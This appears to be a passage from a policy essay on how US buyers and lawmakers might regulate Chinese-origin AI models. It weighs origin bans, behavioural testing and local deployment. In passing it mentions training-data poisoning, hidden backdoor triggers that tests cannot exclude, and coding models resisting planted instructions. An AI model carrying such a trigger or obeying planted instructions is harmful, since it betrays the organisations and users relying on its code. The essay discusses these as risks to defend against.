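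Origin rules are easy to get around, even by accident. A company may not know that a product contains a Chinese model under another name, which is why the chairmen want a bill of materials. The rules also don't protect against an outsider who poisons an American developer's training data. And they may exclude an honest developer's model that is safer for a particular job than the permitted alternative.

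Rules based on tested behaviour treat all developers alike. A buyer could require any coding model to write secure code for the buyer's projects and to resist planted instructions. The developer would know what it had to fix and could dispute a bad result. Testing would also catch many accidental faults in honest developers' models, which rules based on a model's origin ignore. But testing cannot rule out a hidden trigger that would make the model misbehave.

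Rules on how organisations use models can reduce the damage from problems the tests miss. The House committees acknowledge that running Chinese models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of users' data going directly to China. This setup also stops the developer from changing the model later and lets the organisation restrict the model's network access. A ban that treats Airbnb's local copy of Qwen like a service hosted in China ignores these differences.

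Running a model locally does not make the code it writes safer, so the case for an origin rule is stronger for defence software than for a customer-service assistant. The chairmen's proposed ban partly follows this logic by targeting sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but it would also cover federal contract work, sensitive or not.

Governments can also support alternatives. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. More competition would reduce dependence on Chinese developers, even if those developers are all honest.
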